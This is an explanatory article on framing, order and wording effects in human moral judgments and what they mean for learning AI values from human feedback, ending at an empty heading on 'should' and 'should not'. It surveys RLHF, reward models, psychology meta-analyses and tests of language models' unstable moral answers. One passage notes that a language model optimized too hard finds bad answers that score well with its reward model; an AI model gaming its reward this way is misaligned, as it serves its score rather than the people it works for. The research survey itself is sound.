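# Should AI value learning inherit or correct the framing sensitivity of human moral judgments?

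## What are framing effects, and how do they enter a system that learns values from people?

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgment caused by how a case is presented, even though the facts stay the same. The standard example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and they chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

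| Description | Sure programme | Gamble | Share choosing the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The outcomes in the two rows are the same. Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, with 600 deaths otherwise. On average the gamble also saves 200 people, so a person who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either programme. A person who dislikes gambling with lives has a reason to take the sure programme, but that reason applies equally to both rows. Yet a large majority took the sure programme under the first description, and a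 large majority refused it under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which depends on the description. If the programmes are described in terms of lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths and every survivor is a gain, whereas if they are described in terms of deaths, the reference point is no deaths and every death is a loss. Each further life saved or lost weighs a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the sure programme, while losing 400 feels worse than two thirds of losing 600, which favours the gamble.

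University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal. The two percentages come from different groups of people, so they measure a shift in the whole group but can't identify which individuals would have changed their minds. The shift is much larger than the average that *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports across 146 experiments.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* that anyone who answers the disease problem is making a moral judgment, since other people's lives depend on the choice. Psychologists often classify the problem under risk rather than ethics.

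### Valence, order and wording

Framing sensitivity is any change in a judgment caused by how a case or question is presented. The disease problem shows valence framing, which means describing the same outcomes by their good or bad side. Valence framing also affects judgments about the trolley cases that moral philosophers use. People are more likely to approve of diverting a runaway trolley from five workmen towards one when they read about "saving" the five than when they read about "killing" the one, although they know in both cases that five will live and one will die.

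An order effect is a change in how someone judges a case, caused by what they saw before it or by the position of the options. In one trolley case, a bystander flips a switch that sends the trolley towards a single victim. In another, he pushes a man into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that people, including professional philosophers, are more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read the pushing case first, and that it is mostly their judgment of the switch case that changes. Position can matter even when the options are identical. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an old experiment with four identical pairs of stockings in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

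A wording effect comes from the words of the question or of the answer scale. For example, people asked about a victimless taboo act, such as incest between consenting adults, agree more strongly that it is "wrong" than that it is "blameworthy". Part of that gap may arise simply because the two words mean different things. This difficulty affects the whole subject, because two descriptions are equivalent frames only if they agree on every fact relevant to the judgment. Researchers often dispute whether a given pair qualifies, and some do so even for the disease problem.

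### From human judgments to a reward

Value learning means using human choices, ratings or statements to infer what an AI system should aim for, so that nobody has to write the aim down as a formula. The best-known method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and their three-step method became standard.

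The researchers first hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then compared answers that the model had produced and marked which they preferred. The researchers used these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because these prompts had no human labels, the contractors' values could guide this step only through the scores.

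A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, and a language model optimized too hard for its scores will find bad answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the usual safeguard, which is to train the model to maximize the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this training step.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values." The disease problem puts those stated preferences in doubt, because what a person says they prefer can reverse when the same options are described differently.

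The sources of labels have multiplied since 2022. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers, which are programs that check an answer automatically. A verifier can check a proof or a piece of code, but no verifier exists for the question of which disease programme to adopt. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that thousands of contractors still help to improve OpenAI's models, and that some lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI.

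### The choice model and what it leaves out

A comparison reveals only which of two answers a rater picked. To get from picks to scores, the learner needs an assumption about how scores give rise to picks. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, state the usual one, which in plain notation is:

P(a preferred to b) = logistic(β[r(a) − r(b)])

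Here a and b are the two options, and P is the probability that the rater picks a. The reward r(a) is a number for how good option a is by the rater's own standards. Nobody observes this number, and the aim is to estimate it. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100%, and large negative numbers to nearly 0%.

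The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a rater's choices follow the rewards. If a's reward is one unit higher than b's, the rater picks a 73% of the time with β = 1, about 95% of the time with β = 3, and half the time with β = 0. Horter and colleagues note that developers typically hold β fixed, which treats every rater as equally reliable on every comparison. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues treat as the standard for reward models. Training then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to both options' rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

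The formula has two options, a reward for each, and a number for reliability, but no term for the frame. Wu calls the assumption behind this method-independence, meaning that different framings, contexts and annotators are supposed to yield interchangeable answers, so one label per pair is enough. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) find that developers make the same assumption about the interface, taking it to be either irrelevant or good enough to bring out a stable preference. They tested this assumption in an experiment where people compared short stretches of play in a simple driving game. Changing only the question shifted the answers significantly in some settings but not others.

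Adjusting β can't make up for the missing term, at least not for a shift as large as the one in the disease problem. As long as β is above zero, the formula gives the option with the higher reward more than half of the picks. Whichever option has the higher reward, the sure programme or the gamble, should therefore win a majority under both descriptions. Lowering β can move that majority towards 50% but never below it. No single pair of rewards produces both 72% and 22%, even if the learner can choose a separate positive β for each description.

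Whether the reward model receives the frame depends on where the frame appeared. If the words "saved" or "die" are in the prompt, the model receives them as input and can learn the same shift that human raters show, scoring the sure programme high after one prompt and low after the other. But a frame may also be in the instructions to raters, the question above the answer buttons, or the order of the items. The usual training record omits these because it contains only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

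### A worked example

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels on the disease problem, and raters behave as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. Without much thought, the task-writer shows 900 raters the "saved" wording and 100 the "die" wording. The dataset includes each rater's choice but not the wording they saw. The sure programme is chosen by 648 raters (72%) in the first group and 22 (22%) in the second, which is 670 raters, or 67% of the pooled data.

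If the task-writer instead splits the wordings evenly, the sure programme gets 360 votes from one half and 110 from the other, or 47% of the total, and the gamble wins. The sure programme wins only if more than 56% of the labels come from the "saved" wording. With β = 1, the formula gives a reward difference of about +0.71 in favour of the sure programme for the first data set and about −0.12 for the second.

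The raters in both data sets are the same sort of people, with the same dispositions. The learned value changed sign because of a choice the task's writer made, perhaps without realizing it.

Optimisation can then turn a modest majority preference into a near-constant recommendation. Under the objective that Liu and colleagues describe, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e raised to the reward difference divided by τ, where τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model recommends each programme half the time and τ is 0.1, it recommends the sure programme more than 99% of the time after training on the first data set, and about 23% of the time after training on the second. A user who asked either model for advice would see no sign that the recommendation depended on the wording of a form.

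Real developers don't poll a thousand people about one dilemma, but the mechanism in this example is general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons never recover a neutral human preference, only a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function. RLHF also presupposes that the rater has a preference and that the task captures it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that where either assumption fails, a reward model may learn framing effects instead of coherent values.

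Real data sets contain choices of this kind. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected comparisons from two sets of conversations. In one set, they asked raters to pick the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, where raters were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they asked for the more harmful reply. Anyone who trains a single model on both sets has to assume that when raters pick one reply as worse, they would have picked the other if asked for the better one. That may well be true, but these data can't be used to test it, because the question and the type of conversation changed together.

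### Reproduce, remove or record

A developer who knows that the labels depend on the frame has three options. The first is to reproduce the sensitivity, so that the system, like people, leans towards the sure programme when a user writes about survivors and towards the gamble when a user writes about deaths. This copies human judgment most faithfully, but it also lets whoever phrases the question steer the answer.

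Another option is to remove the sensitivity, so that equivalent frames get the same verdict. Horter and colleagues offer one way to attempt this. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each label, and they lower β for the suspect labels so that these count for less in training. Their models learned to prefer the unbiased answers, but they trained and tested on questions that already had a less biased answer marked, such as probability puzzles. The disease problem has no such answer. McDonald and colleagues observe that if the two descriptions really are equivalent, contrary verdicts show that at least one verdict is mistaken but not which one.

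The remaining option is to record the sensitivity as part of what the system learns. The developer stores the frame with each label, so the system learns that support for the sure programme is 72% under one description and 22% under the other. Pooling the labels would lose this information. The system could use it to warn a health official that public support for a plan depends on how the ministry words it, though it couldn't yet tell the official which programme to choose.

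## How strongly do framing, order and wording move human moral judgments?

Reframing the disease problem moved support for the sure programme by 50 percentage points, and few other framing changes have nearly as large an effect. Across many experiments, valence framing shifts moral judgments moderately at most on average. The order of two cases can reverse the majority judgment on one of them while barely changing judgments of the other. Replacing "wrong" with "forbidden" in the question usually moves the average rating by a fraction of a point.

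### Lives saved or lives lost

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 published experiments on valence framing in moral judgment, from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. They screened 3,613 articles from three research databases and kept only those that two of the researchers agreed on. Each experiment had to describe the same moral scenario both positively and negatively, with the same expected outcome. The scenario had to involve harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, social duties or purity. They counted choosing a treatment for somebody else as a moral judgment, but not choosing one's own surgery. They excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers on the trolley track, or that measured behavior in bargaining games.

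Every result is expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In between-subjects designs, where one group reads the positive description and another the negative one, the pooled d was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). For a choice between two options, that means roughly 60% of people choose a given option under one description and 40% choose it under the other. The original disease result converts to a d of about 1.2.

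Results varied widely around this average. About 80% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the estimated spread implies that the shift ranges from almost zero in some designs to a d above 1 in others. McDonald and colleagues compared several kinds of experiment to see what might explain the variation.

| Comparison | Effect sizes (d) | Significant difference? |
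|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

They had also planned to compare men and women, but nearly 40% of the effect sizes came from studies that didn't report the proportion of each. They couldn't tell whether it matters that one option is certain, because most of the experiments copied that feature from the disease problem.

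Of the 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from versions with another catastrophe or a different number of lives. The remaining 36 came from other problems, such as trolley cases. Their average d is about 0.3, based on a rough, unweighted calculation from the averages in the table. The pooled d of 0.50 therefore describes the disease problem and its variants better than it describes moral judgment in general.

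Publication bias probably inflates the average too. Small studies with weak results are scarce in the collection, and suspiciously many results fall right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Journals may have rejected weaker findings, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until a result passed. To correct for this, McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies scatter evenly around the average. It added 93 studies, and d fell to 0.22, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.28. That is about a 55–45 split under one description and 45–55 under the other.

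The correction assumes that missing studies cause the imbalance. If small studies also tended to use stronger cases, the corrected estimate of 0.22 is too low. It is almost certainly too low for the disease problem, because in a later sample of nearly 1,400 academics, framing shifted answers to problems of that type by a d of about 1.

Nineteen of the articles used within-subjects designs, in which the same people judge both descriptions. Their pooled d was 0.67, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.89. This d has a different divisor. It is the average change in a person's answer divided by the standard deviation of those changes, so it does not show that framing is stronger in these designs. If everyone's rating rises by nearly the same half point, the within-subjects d is very large, even though half a point may be unimportant.

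### How many people change their minds?

A 20-point difference between two groups does not necessarily mean that 20% of people change their minds. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, made this inference to estimate that about 80% of judgments would stay the same under a different frame.

Demaree-Cotton cites an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which participants judged a man who lies to a buyer about a known defect in the used car he is selling. They judged the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point gap as the share of people whose answer depended on the order, which leaves 78% who would have answered the same either way. She repeated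 this subtraction for the other experiments that reported usable percentages. Across the 30 statistically significant effects, the share who would have given the same answer ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged 80%.

The subtraction works only if a change of frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Suppose 30% of people would call the lie to the friend worse only if the stranger came first, and 8% only if the friend came first. The two groups would still differ by 22 points, but 38% of people would give answers that depended on the order. With results of 88% and 66%, the share of people with a stable answer could be anywhere from 54% to 78%. For the disease problem, with results of 72% and 22%, the share who would switch could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the highest stability that her data allow.

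McDonald and colleagues similarly argue that a difference between groups is not the probability that the frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that the group difference hides variation between people and between types of judgment. They also criticize her for missing many published studies.

The two reviews hardly disagree on the size of the shifts, however. A 20-point gap around the midpoint converts to a d of about 0.45, close to McDonald and colleagues' uncorrected 0.50. They describe Demaree-Cotton's review as mainly about valence framing, but 26 of her 30 effects are order effects, and the other four come from changing the person in the dilemma from a named stranger to "you". She left out the disease problem because choosing a programme is not the same as judging it morally right. The reviews mainly disagree about how unstable a judgment can be and still be trustworthy.

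Demaree-Cotton notes that if exactly 20% of answers depended on the frame, every person might change a fifth of their answers, or a fifth of people might change all of theirs. She suspects that the real pattern is somewhere in between. The difference matters for value learning because a developer could look for a changeable minority of raters but couldn't screen out a weakness that all raters share.

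Researchers can count how many people change their answer only by showing both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. A weakness of this design is that answering one version can affect how a person answers the next.

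### The order of the cases

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, asked people to resolve dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die. Whether the dilemmas used "kill" or "save" wording strongly influenced their answers. In a second study, the researchers varied the order of the dilemmas. Order mattered in a series with only one kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

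In later experiments, order affected judgments of the switch case but hardly affected judgments of the pushing case, known as the footbridge case. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her review, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged the switch case first, but only 78% did after judging the footbridge case. Acceptance of pushing the man was 48% when that case came first and 46% when it came second. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel found a larger effect on the switch case. In their experiment, 32% of people objected to diverting the trolley when the most agreeable cases came first, and 68% objected when the least agreeable ones did, while objections to pushing rose only from 76% to 80%. Each group had just 25 people, so the exact size of the effect on the switch case is uncertain.

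Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, describe Wiegmann and Waldmann's proposed explanation for the asymmetry. The switch case is ambiguous because a reader can imagine the diverted trolley stopping before it hits anyone, whereas in the footbridge case the five survive only if the man dies. On this account, people become less willing to accept an ambiguous act right after they have rejected an unambiguous one, while their view of the unambiguous act does not change.

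Two other common explanations are that people want their verdicts to look consistent, and that the earlier case draws their attention to something they would otherwise have missed. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, tested both in five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople.

In the first study, participants acted as judges ruling on whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that two other people could receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. In the second study, participants acted as jurors in the trial of shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate to survive. In one case the victim was an apprentice, whom the others killed in his sleep. In the other it was the captain, who had agreed to draw lots and lost.

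| Case and verdict | Case judged first | Case judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis: application granted | 62% | 39% |
| Depression: application granted | 21% | 9% |
| Apprentice killed in his sleep: guilty | 71% | 82% |
| Captain killed after drawing lots: guilty | 37% | 48% |

Most participants granted the multiple sclerosis application when it came first, but most refused it after considering the depression case, which fits a wish to be consistent. The apprentice case showed the opposite effect, with jurors judging the killing of the apprentice more harshly after considering the more sympathetic captain case. The change in verdicts was of borderline significance, but jurors rated the sailors' conduct as clearly less reasonable. In a replication with new participants, 71% gave guilty verdicts when the apprentice case came first and 92% did when it came second. A wish for consistency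 can't explain why people moved away from their previous verdict.

Troop and Lagnado then tested whether the captain case works by alerting jurors to a fairer method of choosing a victim. They had the prosecutor point out that the sailors could have drawn lots, first in neutral terms and later with a vivid story from whaling history. After the vivid version, 37% of jurors mentioned a fairer procedure when asked what the sailors could have done differently, compared with 9% of a control group. Neither speech detectably changed the verdicts. In another study, students convicted in the apprentice case at the same rate, 72%, whether they discussed it in groups of four to six or decided alone. None of the usual explanations accounts for all of these results, so nobody can yet predict which cases will shift or in which direction.

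In a legal system that follows precedent, a verdict influenced by the order of cases can bind later courts. The people giving the verdicts may not notice the influence. In the shipwreck study, 61% of jurors thought the first case hadn't affected their second verdict. Anyone collecting moral judgments therefore takes a risk by relying on raters to report such effects.

Order effects can also be very small. Leloup and colleagues analysed the answers of 37 young volunteers to 64 stories about everyday harm, such as a shelf that might collapse onto a colleague. When the person in the story meant to cause harm, participants assigned an average punishment of 3.74 on a scale from 0 to 6 if they learned of the intention before the outcome, and 3.86 if they learned of it afterwards. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the order of the questions. Asking first how wrong an act was affected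 later ratings of deserved punishment, but asking first about punishment did not affect ratings of wrongness.

### The words of the question

Some psychologists ask whether an act is wrong, and others whether it is forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) reports a test of whether this choice of word affects people's judgments. In the study, 740 people in the United States judged 15 short stories on a nine-point scale of disapproval. Each participant saw one of the four adjectives throughout, either alone or with "morally" in front of it.

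The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The adjective explained about 2% of the variation in ratings. Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. Wording made no detectable difference to judgments about deceit or about moral luck, where two people do the same thing and only one happens to cause harm. Wording mattered more for disgusting behaviour that harms nobody. For instance, adding "morally" lowered average disapproval of unconventional eating from 4.09 to 3.37. None of the wording effects for disgusting or victimless acts moved an average across the midpoint of the scale, so they changed the strength of the verdict but not its direction.

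The same participants were more sensitive to order. Disapproval in the trolley cases averaged 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different moral terms.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, thought this conclusion was premature, because a small effect can still be meaningful and because O'Hara and colleagues showed everyone the different types of story in the same order. In their own experiment, each of 660 participants read three versions of a dilemma about committing a small wrong to prevent a larger one. The act was legal in one version and carried a four-year prison sentence in another, and the third didn't mention the law. Participants rated the act in six ways, including whether it was wrong, blameworthy or impermissible.

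People condemned the act more when it was illegal than when it was legal, with average ratings of 4.37 and 3.35 on a seven-point scale. They did so for every term, but the effect was nearly twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other. This difference is fragile, since it disappeared when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal grouped the data by dilemma instead of by participant. People also answered more harshly when asked what the person should do, or what the best action was, than when asked the other questions.

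If the result holds, "impermissible" is partly about rules, and judgments of "impermissible" and "wrong" differ partly because the words mean different things. Malle (2021) likewise distinguishes four classes of moral judgment. But differences in meaning don't easily explain every discrepancy. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite an experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman in which more people thought that someone should divert the trolley than thought it permissible, even though on almost any moral view, anything a person should do is also permissible.

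A shift of a few tenths of a point can matter if a developer converts ratings into yes-or-no labels, because it can change the label of an act whose ratings cluster near the cut-off. It will rarely change the label of an act that nearly everyone condemns.

### Do expertise and reflection remove the effects?

If careful thinkers were immune to framing and order, a developer could avoid much of the problem by hiring them. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for this immunity under conditions meant to favor expertise and reflection. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and a second trolley case, in which the person either pushes the victim or drops him through a trapdoor. They also answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about lives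 saved and one about deaths.

The researchers asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after each scenario before the question appeared. They took about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

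The philosophers showed a framing effect about as large as the other academics did. On the first disease-type problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% chose it when the options described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Neither the instructions to reflect nor the delay shrank the gap.

The order of the trolley cases mattered just as much. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The rating for pushing the man went from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, 24% of participants rated the two acts the same when the switch case came first, compared with 45% when the pushing case came first. Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the two acts, but it didn't reduce the effect of order. Order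 effects on this measure were slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Familiarity with the material did not help either. Among the philosophers, 77% knew of the trolley problem and the related debate, and 62% knew of framing effects. Those who claimed expertise on these topics, or said they had held stable opinions before the experiment, shifted at least as much as the others. Specialists in ethics rated the two trolley cases alike 26% of the time when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. The other philosophers did so 42% and 52% of the time, respectively. These subgroups are too small to show that specialists are more sensitive to order than other philosophers, but there is no sign in this study that they are less sensitive.

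In an earlier experiment, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect of pursuing it. A developer who uses general principles instead of verdicts on cases may therefore not avoid order effects.

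This finding did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if the switch case came first and 62% if it came second. Among the other academics, the figures were 51% and 58%, a difference in the opposite direction from the one the researchers predicted. The effect of order on judgments about cases has replicated much better than its effect on judgments about principles.

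Other comparisons between experts and laypeople have had mixed results. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing, having preregistered their predictions and analysis. In one scenario, a man can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Participants rated a claim that he should do so, worded to mention either the five people he would save or the one he would kill. The wording significantly affected the laypeople but not the philosophers. On a version of the disease problem, framing significantly affected both groups, and the effect was the largest in the study.

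Across all five scenarios, the philosophers' shift was somewhat smaller, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Horvath and Wiegmann accepted that the shark case result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, but they still expect it to replicate. Even if it does, they argue, nobody can tell without an experiment which framings experts will resist.

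Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that both philosophers and laypeople judged a dilemma differently depending on whether it was about "you" or a named person, though the two groups shifted in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in either group and suspect that none exists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to framing effects on the disease problem. The evidence gives little reason to expect stable answers from experts, though hiring them may have other advantages.

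### Hypothetical cases, Western samples and single answers

Almost all of this evidence concerns hypothetical life-or-death emergencies involving strangers, with no consequences for the participant. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, report that nearly 80% of published studies on how reasoning affects moral judgment used dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others. They warn against generalizing from such cases to everyday morality. They also consider the order effects small, because order moved the rating of the switch case by only about half a point out of seven in the 2012 experiment with philosophers. The effect was twice as large in the 2015 experiment, but even a full point would not turn firm condemnation into approval.

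Ordinary moral convictions may be steadier. Demaree-Cotton cites research on other kinds of judgment in which framing effects weakened or vanished when people held strong attitudes or had a personal stake. She expects the same for everyday moral questions on which people have firm views, but notes that researchers have yet to confirm it. If so, framing would be the biggest problem for a value learner on questions where opinion is weak or divided, and these may well be the questions on which its developers most want human guidance.

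The samples are also narrow. In the 2015 study, 98% of participants were American. O'Hara and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, and Troop and Lagnado recruited mostly British residents of England and Wales. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and non-students, which eases concerns about age and education but provides little evidence about culture.

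Most experiments also record a single answer from each person, in a single format. *Moral preference reversals*, by Sager and co-authors, reports six experiments with 719 participants showing that the format can reverse a moral ranking. People who rated acts separately judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When people compared the two acts side by side, the ranking reversed. A developer who collects ratings and one who collects comparisons could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two acts.

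A single answer also can't show whether the person would say the same thing next week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, observe that researchers have largely neglected this question. Suppose 10% of people would change their verdict on a case if they read it again in identical words. If an experiment showed the same people both frames and 25% switched, that figure would overstate the frame's influence, because some of them would have switched anyway. Comparing separate groups avoids this error, since random changes of mind largely cancel out in the averages, but it can miss the frame's effect if it pushes people in opposite directions.

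## How much do language models' moral answers change with framing?

A language model can judge the same case thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore compare how often its verdict changes when they reword the case and when they repeat it verbatim. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the presentation changes. Published flip rates range from about 7% for trivial edits to more than 50% for a change of labels in a small, older model. Some of the largest figures overstate framing sensitivity because they include random variation, scoring errors or changes to the facts.

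These rates matter for value learning because developers use both people and language models as raters, and a reward model can learn a framing effect from the labels of either. Developers have since replaced most of the models named below, so each figure describes a system as it was when tested.

### Labels and the order of the options

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) gave several language models similar choices and reported that most, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this test with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and got nearly identical results. But when they relabeled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always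 chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

Takemoto's program distributed the options unevenly between labels, so a model that always picked the same label wrongly appeared to have moral preferences. When the options differed in the number of people, "Case 1" favoured the larger group about 75% of the time. When the choice was between pets and humans, "Case 1" favoured the pets equally often. A model that answered "Case 1" to everything would therefore seem to care about saving more lives and to prefer pets to people.

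Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either position. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time and showed almost no preference on most dimensions. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed preferences, but on many dimensions these differed substantially from those Takemoto reported.

Using the balanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg gave four open models 16 versions of each prompt that differed in labels, order, punctuation and small details of the instructions. The first three rows below give the share of answers that differed from the answers to the original version.

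| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1/Case 2" becomes "(A)/(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two scenarios swap places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Only the labels swap places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| *Same answer in all 16 versions* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed would change its answer half the time, so Llama 2 7B did no better than guessing. The last row is a strict test, because a model that departed from its original answer only 10% of the time, independently in each of the other 15 versions, would give the same answer throughout in 21% of cases. The models also answered with some randomness, so a few of the changes would have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same.

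The instability of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, depended on what was at stake. Oh and Demberg used scenarios that differed in only one respect and counted a flip if any of three versions produced a different answer. Pure guessing would produce a flip 75% of the time. The model's average flip rate was 16% when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70% when it was between men and women. The model therefore had fairly firm preferences on the first two questions and almost none on the third. If it has no reason to save a man rather than a woman, a label may determine its forced choice.

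Oh and Demberg draw a harsher conclusion, that these models can't weigh several moral values at once. Their evidence is a control test in which one option killed pedestrians and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% of the time with letters, so it could do the task, and its answers became unstable only in dilemmas. But a model that weighed the values properly would show the same pattern if they were nearly balanced. The instability does undermine any claim about a model's moral preferences that rests on a single prompt.

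Order still affects newer models' answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, all with reasoning switched off. The models read pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and chose the worse violation. The researchers used these choices to rank seven principles at each of six levels of severity. They then reversed the order of the two stories in every pair.

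In 24 of the 60 sets, the choices gave no consistent ranking because the model judged one violation worse than a second, the second worse than a third, and the third worse than the first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of choices that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in three of its six comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad. But a ranking of seven principles depends on 21 pairs, and a single close pair can change it, so these figures don't mean most individual choices reversed.

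Averaging hid these problems and made some models seem to have a stable moral hierarchy. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices across severity levels and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

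### "Should" and "should not"

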